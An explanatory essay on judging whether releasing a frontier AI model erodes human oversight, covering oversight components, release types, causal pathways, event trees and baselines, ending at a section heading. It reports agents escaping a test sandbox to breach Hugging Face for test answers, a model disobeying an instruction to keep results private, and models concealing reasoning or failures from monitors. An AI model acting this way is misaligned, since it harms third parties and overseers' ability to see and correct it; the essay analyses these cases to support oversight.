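# How to assess whether releasing a frontier AI model threatens human oversight and other shared goods

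## Human oversight as a shared property, and the decision to release a model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The company that builds one has to decide whether to release it to people outside the company, and in what form. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of such models into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which include effects on jobs and on human autonomy. Damage to society's ability to oversee AI is largely a systemic risk, and it is hard to assess, partly because no victim comes forward to report it.

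In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Agents are systems that carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* lists the attack as one of several incidents that added to fears of humans losing control of AI. Hugging Face was a victim in the ordinary sense. It could describe the intrusion, repair its systems and ask OpenAI to take responsibility for the damage.

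Developers were also losing some of their ability to monitor their models in the same year. Researchers at AI companies watch their models partly through chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that this may work less well as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says more bluntly that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Nobody can bill OpenAI for this loss, but everyone who relies on developers to catch a misbehaving model, including Hugging Face, is a little worse off because the next intrusion is more likely to go unnoticed.

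### What makes a property shared

A shared property is a condition of society that many people rely on and no one can secure alone. Economists have two related concepts. A public good, such as street lighting, benefits everyone in reach whether or not they pay, and one person's benefit takes nothing from another's. A commons, such as a fishery, is also open to all, but heavy use depletes it. Human oversight of AI shares features of both. People who never use a chatbot benefit when a regulator catches a dangerous fault, but the regulator's staff have limited time, and every new system takes up some of it.

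As with a fishery, a developer that weakens human oversight bears only a small part of the harm, while the burden of protecting it falls entirely on those who hold back. OpenAI complained of this when it described its pause in training and evaluating its most capable models in September 2026. It paused at "a real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other companies kept to comparable standards.

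*Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) reaches a similar view by different reasoning. It argues that because no one can directly supervise every decision an algorithm makes, oversight has to work as a "distributed social capacity", with people in many roles able to recognise when a system has gone beyond reasonable bounds. The paper describes what oversight would have to be, but does not show that any society has this capacity.

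Three other properties have the same structure. A trustworthy information environment lets people find out what is true without checking everything themselves. Working elections let voters choose freely and give the losers a reason to accept the count. Dispersed power means that no company, state or person can impose its will on everyone else. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that power was passing from states to a small number of companies and individuals, Business Standard reports. Oversight has some priority over the other three properties because people who cannot see what AI systems do will struggle to tell whether those systems are harming the rest.

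### The five components of oversight capacity

Oversight capacity is the ability of people and institutions to see, understand, judge in time and correct what AI systems do. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk and work out what a single overseer needs. The person must have causal power (they can do something that would avert the harm), epistemic access (they know that harm threatens and which action would avert it), self-control (they can decide on that action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (they want to avert the harm).

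To judge a release, it helps to divide oversight into five slightly different components: information, understanding, time and attention, authority to stop or correct, and independence. Epistemic access becomes information and understanding, because people can lack the facts or fail to make sense of them, for different reasons. Self-control becomes time and attention, since it depends on these in practice. Fitting intentions become independence, because an institution's intentions are largely a matter of whom it depends on.

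Information means a true record of what the system did, but agents can supply a false one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes written reasoning that does not reflect what drove an agent's actions, and reports that conceal failures. Business Standard, citing unnamed sources who spoke to the news outlet Axios, reports that some unreleased models have shown signs of hiding their reasoning from human monitors. This would be serious if outsiders could confirm it. Information is failing when the people in charge of a system keep learning about its errors from those it has harmed and seldom from their own logs.

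A complete record is of little use to reviewers who cannot understand it. They rely instead on indirect signs of correctness. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced programmers who trusted that an agent would do what its stated plan said, and who assumed that code was right because it passed its tests. Other users took a fluent style or citations as signs of accuracy. A simple way to check reviewers' understanding is to ask them why an output is right and see whether their answer refers to its content.

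Time and attention are the part of oversight most like a fishery, since overuse depletes them. Agents produce actions faster than anyone can read them, and they ask permission so often that users stop checking what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". Attention also lapses when too little happens. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that their mind inevitably wanders. The warning sign is an approval rate that rises towards 100 per cent while the time spent on each approval falls, with no matching improvement in the system.

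Authority is the power to change the outcome. If a stop button doesn't work, or an organisation habitually ignores its reviewers, the overseer has only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options". Public bodies can face the same problem on a larger scale, for example when a regulator orders a company to withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied. Assessors can look for objections that overseers raised in time but that changed nothing.

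Independence is the easiest component of oversight to overlook. An overseer who relies on the overseen party for facts, income or expertise tends to adopt that party's view. Business Standard notes that many governments depend on AI companies both for access to the systems and for information about what they can do. The companies have a similar problem because they now use AI in safety research. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has conceded that "we may not be able to trust the work of the AI system". One test of independence is whether the overseer has anything left to judge by after setting aside everything the developer or the model supplied.

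Sterz and colleagues hold that each of their conditions is necessary, and the same is true of the five components. Excellent information does not make up for a lack of power to act, so an average score across the five components would be misleading.

### Three levels of overseer

The developer sees training, internal tests and usage across all customers, and it can retrain or withdraw the model. The organisations and people who use the model see their own cases in context, which the developer mostly cannot, and they can reject an output or stop using the product. Public institutions (regulators, courts, legislatures, universities and the press) see the least from day to day, but only they can compel disclosure or make rules that bind every company.

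*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a compatible scheme for oversight of a single task. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to mitigate risk, so it has to be someone's assigned job, and divides it into layers. In a hospital, a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient provides real-time oversight. A system designer who notices performance drifting over many patients and retrains the model provides systemic oversight, and an officer who uses patient reports to order that retraining provides compliance oversight.

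These layers depend on one another, and so do the three levels. If radiologists stop noticing errors, the designer's data will show no problem and the health regulator will receive no reports. An assessor who interviews only the developer can therefore mistake users' failure to notice errors for an absence of errors.

### Why a named reviewer is not enough

A simpler check is whether a human signs off. The best-known rule of this kind is Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. As Gaube and colleagues summarise it, people must oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the Act expects these people to be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong), interpret outputs, intervene, and override, reverse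 or disregard what the system produces.

Of the five components, the list deals with information, understanding and authority. It treats attention mainly as something the overseer must maintain, and it omits independence. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks contain little about whether overseers can realistically meet such requirements at each decision point. Because Article 14 applies to one system at a time, a thousand hospitals could each appoint a competent reviewer and comply, even as the number of radiologists in the country who could read a scan unaided fell.

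Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted legislation, that prescribe human oversight of the algorithms governments use in decisions such as bail, welfare and child protection. He found two flaws in these policies. First, most of the research he reviewed suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight required. Second, because the policies assume that they can, the presence of a human makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. This gives "a false sense of security" and lets vendors and agencies shift blame for errors to front-line workers. Gaube and colleagues describe the same problem as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it.

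Green would keep a role for human judgement under a proposal he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in the decision at all, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after that justification had passed public and democratic review.

It is unclear how far his critique applies to frontier models, because his cases were mostly risk scores, which are far simpler than an agent that writes and runs its own code. The research is also less one-sided than his summary suggests. Sterz and colleagues call the results mixed and cite operators who did catch automated errors, but Mitchell and colleagues give good reasons to think that agents make the overseer's job harder. Someone assessing a release can reasonably treat a rule requiring a human reviewer as evidence only that the role exists, until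 somebody has shown that the people in that role catch errors and can act on them.

### Kinds of release, and the documents that come with them

With limited access, a company lets chosen customers or researchers use a model, usually under contract. With a public interface, anyone can use the model through an app or other software, but it stays on machines the company controls, so the company can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or switch the model off. If the company instead publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

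No kind of release is best for every aspect of oversight. Limited access keeps the authority to stop a model centralized, but it leaves few outsiders able to study the model and concentrates its power among a few people. Published weights let any university examine the model's internals, which is good for information and independence but bad for the authority to correct. A public interface falls somewhere between, depending largely on how much the company lets independent researchers study the underlying model.

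Withholding a model does not remove all danger either, since the company's own use of it (internal deployment) carries risks. The model can still help build its successor, and Business Standard describes the worry that this could speed up development and leave researchers less time to evaluate the next model.

In most places, the developer alone decides whether to release a model. Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage the risks remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law. Staff do not always agree with the developer's decision. Business Standard reports that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have raised concerns that the companies' most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely.

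An assessor will usually start from documents that the company itself has written:

- A safety framework is a standing policy on how the company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework.
- A system card accompanies a particular model and reports which tests the company ran, what they found and what safeguards it added.
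- A risk report takes a wider view than a single launch. It sets out how much danger the company believes its models pose at a given date, with safeguards in place, and the reasoning behind that belief.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the older frameworks concentrated on deploying finished models and paid less attention to what happens during development. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI now also writes a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough, before training runs that it expects to raise a model's capabilities meaningfully. This widens the period under review, but the developer still does the reviewing, so the review is not independent. These documents also mostly describe the model and its safeguards, so evidence about whether courts or clinics can keep up with the model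 usually has to come from elsewhere.

### How much authority people should keep

In late 2026 the leading AI companies were arguing in public about whether a society that hands a decision to AI might be losing something or making a sensible choice. Early in November OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" (AI that far surpasses human intelligence) and that this requirement should ultimately constrain progress, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

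Three days later, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed sources in reporting that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely pass authority to superintelligent systems. The argument is that once AI demonstrably cures diseases or prevents disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical, much as it would make sense for people to drive less once self-driving cars had proved safer. Mills also cited Amodei's remark in February that people should hand over to AI the decisions on which lives and safety depend, and his view that in many other cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company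 trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called the charge absurd. His post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full, separated the question of whether AI should govern from the question of whether it should do whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He opposed letting AI govern for the same reason he rejected autocracy, which is that a society should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, even if it would get better decisions. He called his view on whole tasks mixed. He favoured letting AI do them in many cases but wanted caution where jobs are at stake or where AI does safety research, and possibly limits where AI builds its own successors. He wrote that no single party should settle all this, and that society, governments, companies and individual consumers would each decide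 some of it. He also accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling products that automate just as much.

His distinction is useful, but Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the industry finds the two questions increasingly hard to separate. The difficulty shows in AI development, where Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to the company's stock-market filing. The Straits Times points out that Amodei did not say where limits on AI building AI should fall.

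Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gives the strongest reason to doubt that human oversight will last on its own. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay whose views are his own and not necessarily the company's, he imagines a firm whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and allocates capital better than people can. If human involvement only slows the firm down, its owners have a strong incentive to step back. Once competition pushes enough firms to do the same, people lose their primacy over commerce, and perhaps over politics, without anyone having voted for it. Each step only automates a task, but together the steps look much like a transfer of governing power.

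Probably no company has an answer to this. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the report on Anthropic was uncharitable and that Amodei's reply matches his public record. Mowshowitz also argues that the suggested alternatives to handover are either worse or unstable, and that the only sound one he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI. OpenAI has since proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, but it is still unclear how such limits would work.

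Altman, Wang and Amodei all say publicly that people should keep the power to govern, which gives an assessment a starting point. On that basis, the loss to look for is a decline in people's ability to see what they have delegated, judge it and take it back. For example, a hospital that lets a model read its scans has delegated a great deal, but it loses little of that ability if it keeps its radiologists in practice, audits the results and could return to the old method next month. An assessor who believes that every decision ceded to a machine is itself a loss would judge the same hospital more harshly, and should declare that view at the start because later evidence will not settle it.

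The assessor states which shared property is at stake, traces how the release could harm it, and chooses a baseline for comparing the world after the release. The next steps are to consider the evidence, set the threshold at which the company must restrict, delay or refuse the release, establish who has to prove what, and make the decision.

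## Tracing how a release could weaken oversight

A pathway is a chain of causes leading from a release to damage to a shared property. Writing one out makes an assessor explain how a model's abilities would weaken oversight. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses this method to study far larger catastrophes, but its main rule for the links in a chain also applies here: "Each arrow requires a separate empirical or theoretical argument." For example, proof that a model can write persuasive text does not show that voters will read it, believe it or vote differently because of it.

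Six pathways are worth checking for any frontier model.

| Pathway | Chain of causes | Component of oversight it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Acting outside authorised scope | An agent has a broad task and wide access → it gets round a restriction → it acts where nobody authorised it to → overseers notice too late | Information; authority to stop or correct |
| Harder monitoring becomes normal | A developer builds a stronger model whose reasoning is harder to read → the model sells → rivals accept the same loss to keep up → monitors across the industry catch less | Information; understanding |
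| Output outgrows review | The model makes code, reports and applications cheap → organisations produce far more of them → the number of competent reviewers barely grows → each item gets less scrutiny | Time and attention |
| Deference and lost skill | The model's advice is usually good → people stop checking it → they fall out of practice, and newcomers never learn → they miss serious errors | Understanding; independence |
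| Institutions stop needing people | The model takes over work that staff or citizens used to do → their refusal to cooperate loses its force → leaders can ignore their objections | Authority to stop or correct; independence |
| Faster successors | The model does a growing share of AI research → the next model arrives sooner → testers and regulators have less time to study it → they decide knowing less | Time and attention; understanding |

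### An agent that exceeds its authority

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 followed the first of these chains almost exactly. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, inside a test area that it had meant to isolate from the internet. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had left off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. The models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face because they had inferred that the company might have the answers to the test.

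*OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. By the time the two companies' teams were in contact, Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and begun to reconstruct what had happened. The damage to oversight, as distinct from the damage to Hugging Face, was that for about a week the people responsible for the agents did not know what the agents had done.

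OpenAI had an earlier chance to intervene. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that by 26 May an internal team had noticed models under test reaching the open internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". An assessor who draws this pathway should therefore treat noticing and responding as separate steps, since a company can be good at noticing problems but poor at responding to them.

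### Harm that comes before release

OpenAI said that the unreleased model in the attack was an internal-only research prototype that it had never intended to release. Avcioglu reports that this model drove most of the activity, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. A safety review scheduled for the prototype's launch would never have taken place, because no launch was planned.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes a second case, in which another unreleased OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them publicly. OpenAI withdrew the model until it had better safeguards, but apparently did not tell the public until at least ten weeks later. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were never passengers.

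Internal deployment and release pose different risks. A model used inside the company has few users, but it may run without its usual safeguards and have access to the company's code, experiments and training systems. Staff with privileged access could misuse it, and outsiders can see very little. A released model normally has safeguards, but it reaches many more people, whose habits and institutions adjust to it. Transformer notes that California's SB 53, then the only one of three American state laws on the subject in effect, requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. The law sets no minimum standard for managing that risk, and the largest developers send their regular risk reports to a state office privately.

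An essay in Breakthrough Journal takes a more sceptical view of the same incidents. It argues that every high-profile case involved models in settings designed to test their limits, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment (actions that depart from what a model's makers or users intend) in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. This objection has some force when a company plans to offer a model through a public interface with its safeguards on, but much less when it plans to publish the weights, because a copy stripped of its safeguards is closer to what OpenAI was testing. The objection also does not address whether a company notices what its own agents are doing, which depends more on the company than on the model.

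The ways a model could weaken oversight depend on release to different degrees. A model can act outside its authorised scope, or be used to build faster successors, without any release. Models can become harder to monitor while still inside the developer, but rivals feel little pressure to make the same change until customers can compare the products. Human review can also fall behind inside the developer, and a release then spreads the problem to courts, journals and hospitals. A whole society will defer to a model only if the model is widely used. Institutions can stop needing people after a release much narrower than a public launch, such as a contract with one government ministry.

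### Pressure on monitors, reviewers and users

A model can become harder to monitor without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer finds that its model performs better when it writes out less of its reasoning. Researchers can test how much this change reduces monitorability (how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions). The problem spreads to other models only if customers choose the stronger model and other developers copy the change. Tests of the first model can't show whether that will happen, so an assessor also needs evidence of whether competitors gave up readable reasoning after earlier launches, and whether any that kept it still found buyers.

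Anthropic's figures on its own agents give some idea of how human review can fall behind output. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at once on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens. A separate system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person.

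This may be sensible, since no staff could read the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed that month. But human reviewers then depend almost entirely on software to choose what they look at, so their oversight depends on how reliably the software catches serious cases. A release could make the problem worse than it is in the laboratory, because a hospital or small firm that buys similar agents may also get more output than its staff can read, but without Anthropic's filters.

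There is direct evidence that some ordinary users defer to AI assistants. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed real conversations on a large scale and found users who treated the assistant as an authority figure. In some conversations, the assistant wrote complete scripts for personal decisions involving the user's values, and users appeared to follow them word for word. Conversations with the potential for disempowerment also became more common over time in the user-feedback data, though the researchers could not say why.

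The study supports the early part of the chain, in which people stop checking. It concerns individuals' beliefs and choices, so it cannot show that auditors or radiologists defer in the same way, or that anyone has lost a skill. Those later steps need evidence from the professions.

### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues consider how humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI system schemes or seeks power. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by an organisation that gives careers advice, breaks their argument into six claims:

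1. Large systems such as economies and governments serve human interests, at least roughly.
2. Several things keep them doing so, including votes, consumer demand and the systems' reliance on human labour and thinking.
3. Systems that rely less on people and more on advanced AI will serve human interests less well.
4. AI may beat people to key roles, partly because it can pursue its instructions more ruthlessly, and this would pull the systems further from human interests.
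5. When one system goes wrong, others become more likely to follow, as when powerful companies influence a government.
6. People could therefore lose power gradually and perhaps permanently. In the extreme case, humanity could die out.

This argument relies mainly on competition, as does Dean Ball's essay. Once firms and governments rely on AI, a board that overrules its AI sees the share price collapse, or officials discover that they do not understand their own systems well enough to change them. The early adopters never feel that they are losing power, because the technology works for them.

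Reliance on labour matters most for human oversight. To apply an unlawful rule, a welfare office needs the cooperation of hundreds of caseworkers, some of whom may refuse or call a journalist. If a model processes the claims, the office needs the cooperation only of whoever writes the instructions. Citizens can still vote, but they lose a check on the office between elections.

Tom Davidson's *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of notes that he calls very rough, raises the most detailed objections. Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that some will still own the capital and receive the income from AI, which governments can tax. Most people might therefore lose power, but to other people. He also cannot see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that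 a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Because the process would be slow, he argues, people could respond as it unfolded, with better knowledge and tools than they have today.

Defenders of the paper reply that people can legally own something without controlling it. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, yet the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and people without wages have nothing to fall back on if the state stops enforcing them. AI that produces most of what people read and watch could also change what they want, so their spending power would be a weaker check than Davidson supposes. An AI system that serves an institution also may not serve the person who heads it.

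Critics have noticed that the royal example can also be used against the thesis, because kings lost their power through civil wars, revolutions and executions, which nobody at the time could have overlooked. Davidson tried to construct the best case for the thesis and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagined about 20 frontier companies, hundreds of firms adapting those companies' models, and customers who increasingly preferred AI that flattered them and played down distant risks.

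Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the gradual scenarios contain feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. They show society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition", he writes, although people who feel threatened by a technology usually organise against it. This is a serious gap in the argument for these scenarios. But resistance requires leverage, which people lose in these scenarios, so the objection is most convincing for the early years, when strikes and elections still have force.

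An assessor need not decide whether everybody would lose power or only most people, since either way most people could no longer correct the institutions that govern them. Davidson's objection that the argument is too abstract to assess is harder to answer. An assessor can address it by identifying a particular institution and the people whose cooperation it needs now, then determining what happens when they refuse and whether this model would let the institution manage without them.

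A developer may be unable to control the last step in a chain from release to harm, even when the chain is concrete. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a chain in which capable AI comes into wide use, displaces people from their jobs and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. Whether they can afford those needs depends on taxes and welfare. The paper concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen later in the chain, in how society integrates AI and provides for people. Delaying one model might give a government time to act, but the government would still have to provide for people who lose their jobs.

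### A model that helps to build the next one

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" is the second-highest level on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement), and according to Mint, it means the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude collaborated with people or led in more than 90 per cent of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

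The method leaves room for doubt. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then rated the level of automation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that the industry has no standard method. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the figures would probably change if developers coordinated to slow frontier AI development.

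Even if the 26 per cent figure were exactly right, it would support only the first arrow of the chain, because the share of work that AI does doesn't measure how much faster the whole project goes. Suppose that a project takes 100 days and that AI does 26 days' worth of it ten times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The project then takes 74 + 2.6 days, or about 77, because the work that people still do takes up most of the time. The effect would be much larger if AI also sped up the slowest steps, such as deciding which experiments to run.

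The next arrow, from faster development to less study of each model, is also disputable. If AI speeds up safety testing as much as development, testers could learn as much as before in fewer days. Anthropic reported that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July, and about 12 per cent of the AI-driven part. The company calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research needs expertise more than computing power. Computing power also does not help courts or legislatures, which work at much the same pace however quickly models arrive.

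An assessor should therefore ask when the company began using the model internally, when outside testers got access, and how long they had before the company used it to develop its successor. A compulsory waiting period would protect that testing time directly, while refusing a public release would protect it only if other developers were planning to use the model to build their own.

### Turning a pathway into an event tree

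An event tree assigns probabilities to the steps in a causal chain. It starts from an event and lists the safeguards in the order they could stop it. For each safeguard, the assessor estimates the chance that it fails if all the earlier ones have failed. Multiplying these probabilities gives the share of events that get past every safeguard.

Suppose an agent acts outside its authorised scope, and the developer's monitor, the customer's staff and an outside regulator can each catch the action in time. The numbers below are invented.

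| Safeguard | Chance of failure, tested alone | Chance of failure after the earlier safeguards have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's monitor | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Customer's staff | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Regulator | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| All three | 0.024 | 0.144 |

If the safeguards fail independently, the assessor can multiply the figures from the separate tests to estimate the chance that a serious out-of-scope action goes uncorrected (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024). With ten such actions a year, roughly one would go uncorrected every four years.

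But suppose the staff relax whenever the monitor raises no alarm, so they miss 90 per cent of the actions it misses and only 15 per cent of those it flags. Their overall failure rate is still 0.3, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3, so a test of the staff alone would not show the problem. The regulator hears about most cases from the developer or the customer, and fails 80 per cent of the time when neither has noticed. The chance that all three fail is now 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.144, which means 1.44 uncorrected actions a year, six times as many as before.

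The tree can also help to choose a remedy. In this example, halving the monitor's failure rate would halve the total to 0.72 a year, if the other figures stayed the same. The total would fall further, to 0.48, if the staff instead checked for themselves and missed 30 per cent of cases whatever the monitor did.

Event trees suit sudden failures with a clear beginning. A profession's growing deference to a model has no clear starting date, and it feeds on itself, because lost skill leads to more deference, which leads to more lost skill. A single product of probabilities describes such loops badly. Sienicki and Sienicki, who study the largest risks of this kind, decline to put a number on them. For slow pathways, it is usually better to describe the steps in words and attach to each one something that people can observe.

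### Where pathway analysis goes wrong

The most obvious danger is missing a pathway. An analysis that begins on launch day would have left out the Hugging Face attack. One remedy is to work backwards as well as forwards, taking each component of oversight and asking what could remove it. The list should also include ways a release might help. Hugging Face used open-source models to investigate the attack, so an earlier decision to release a model had made that oversight easier.

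Other causal chains are a problem because no evidence could refute them. An analyst might say that people are losing control when companies that hand decisions to AI do badly, and that success is luring people into dependence when those companies do well. Both may be true, but a theory that fits every outcome can't help anyone decide whether to release the model. Before the release, the assessor should write down what evidence would refute each link in the chain. For instance, if reviewers catch the same proportion of planted errors after their workload doubles, the claim that output is growing faster than people can review it is wrong in that organisation, at least for now.

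An assessor should also check that every step in a chain assumes the model has the same abilities. The essay in Breakthrough Journal argues that a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, is inconsistent in this way because it assumes AI could secretly take over enough industry to overheat the planet but could not make more nuclear warheads.

Finally, an analyst may blame one model for a trend across the industry. Users were already deferring to many assistants before any particular launch, so a new model may add little. The opposite mistake is to excuse every model because each adds little, when their combined effect can be large. To determine how much of the loss one release caused, an assessor has to work out what would have happened without it.

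## Choosing what to compare the release with

The marginal effect of a release is the difference it makes, given what is already available:

marginal effect = expected state of the shared property without the release − expected state with it

If higher scores mean better oversight, a positive result means damage. Both terms are probability-weighted averages because both worlds are still in the future when the company decides. People can later measure only one of those worlds, so the baseline is often partly a guess, and a different guess can change the conclusion.

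### Three baselines for one release

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two years ago the reviewers in some profession caught 90 per cent of the errors that testers planted in their work, and that today they catch 80 per cent. A company is about to release a model. The assessor expects the figure to be 74 per cent in a year if the release goes ahead, and 75 per cent if it doesn't, because rivals will release similar models anyway.

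| Baseline | Errors caught | Loss, if the figure after release is 74 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| The world today | 80 per cent | 6 points |
| The world in which rivals release anyway | 75 per cent | 1 point |
| A fixed past date (two years ago) | 90 per cent | 16 points |

Today's figure is the easiest baseline to check, because an assessor can measure it. But an assessor who uses it also attributes to the release everything else that happens during the year, including what rivals do.

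Comparing the release with a world in which rivals release anyway comes closest to measuring its marginal effect, if the forecast of what rivals will do is right. But if ten companies would each release a similar model whatever the others did, each can truthfully show that its own release makes almost no difference.

A comparison with a fixed past date shows how much oversight is left. It doesn't measure the release's marginal effect, because it includes every loss since that date, even those due to staff cuts or poor training. The date should come before AI could have affected the indicator (the quantity that stands for some component of oversight). If nobody was measuring the indicator then, as is often the case, the assessor can take a measurement now and keep it as the reference point for all later releases.

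Anthropic faced a similar choice when it defined a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one way to meet the threshold is for AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as each of two baselines: the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without such help. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, but AI keeps it at the old rate. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI but no faster than before, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as met.

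A rule that requires a change against both baselines is harder to trigger than one that requires a change against either. For oversight, it is safer to investigate when either comparison shows a serious loss. If reviewers already miss a quarter of the errors, that is reason to investigate even when the release's marginal effect is small.

### Where the idea of marginal risk comes from

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of comparison into a procedure. It is used to assess how much a model with published weights adds to the existing risk that people will carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), an earlier policy brief from the same group had suggested comparing open models with either closed models or earlier technologies.

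The procedure has six steps. They were designed for misuse, but they can also be applied to damage to oversight, for example at a tribunal that might receive more AI-written appeals than its judges can read:

1. Specify the threat. People use the model to file long, plausible appeals at almost no cost.
2. Establish the existing risk. Count the AI-written appeals that already arrive.
3. Examine the existing defences, such as fees, page limits and clerks who sift the cases.
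4. Gather evidence of the marginal risk. Estimate how many more appeals this model would add.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the addition. The tribunal might be able to raise its fees next month but need three years to appoint more judges.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as the assumption that other companies' models will not improve in the meantime.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to earlier research on misuse and found too little evidence to establish the marginal risk of open models. They also found that some disagreements arose because researchers had studied different steps under different assumptions.

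Others soon adopted the procedure. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) uses it to argue that an AI model used in search should be compared with existing web search. The paper also points out that the procedure sets no exact criteria for the assessment. Two assessors could complete all six steps, agree on the size of the addition and still disagree about whether it is acceptable.

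AI companies now use marginal reasoning for a different purpose. Kapoor and colleagues asked what a kind of model adds to the tools people already have. The companies' policies instead use competitors as the baseline, and a company can use the comparison to justify weaker safeguards or going ahead with a release.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

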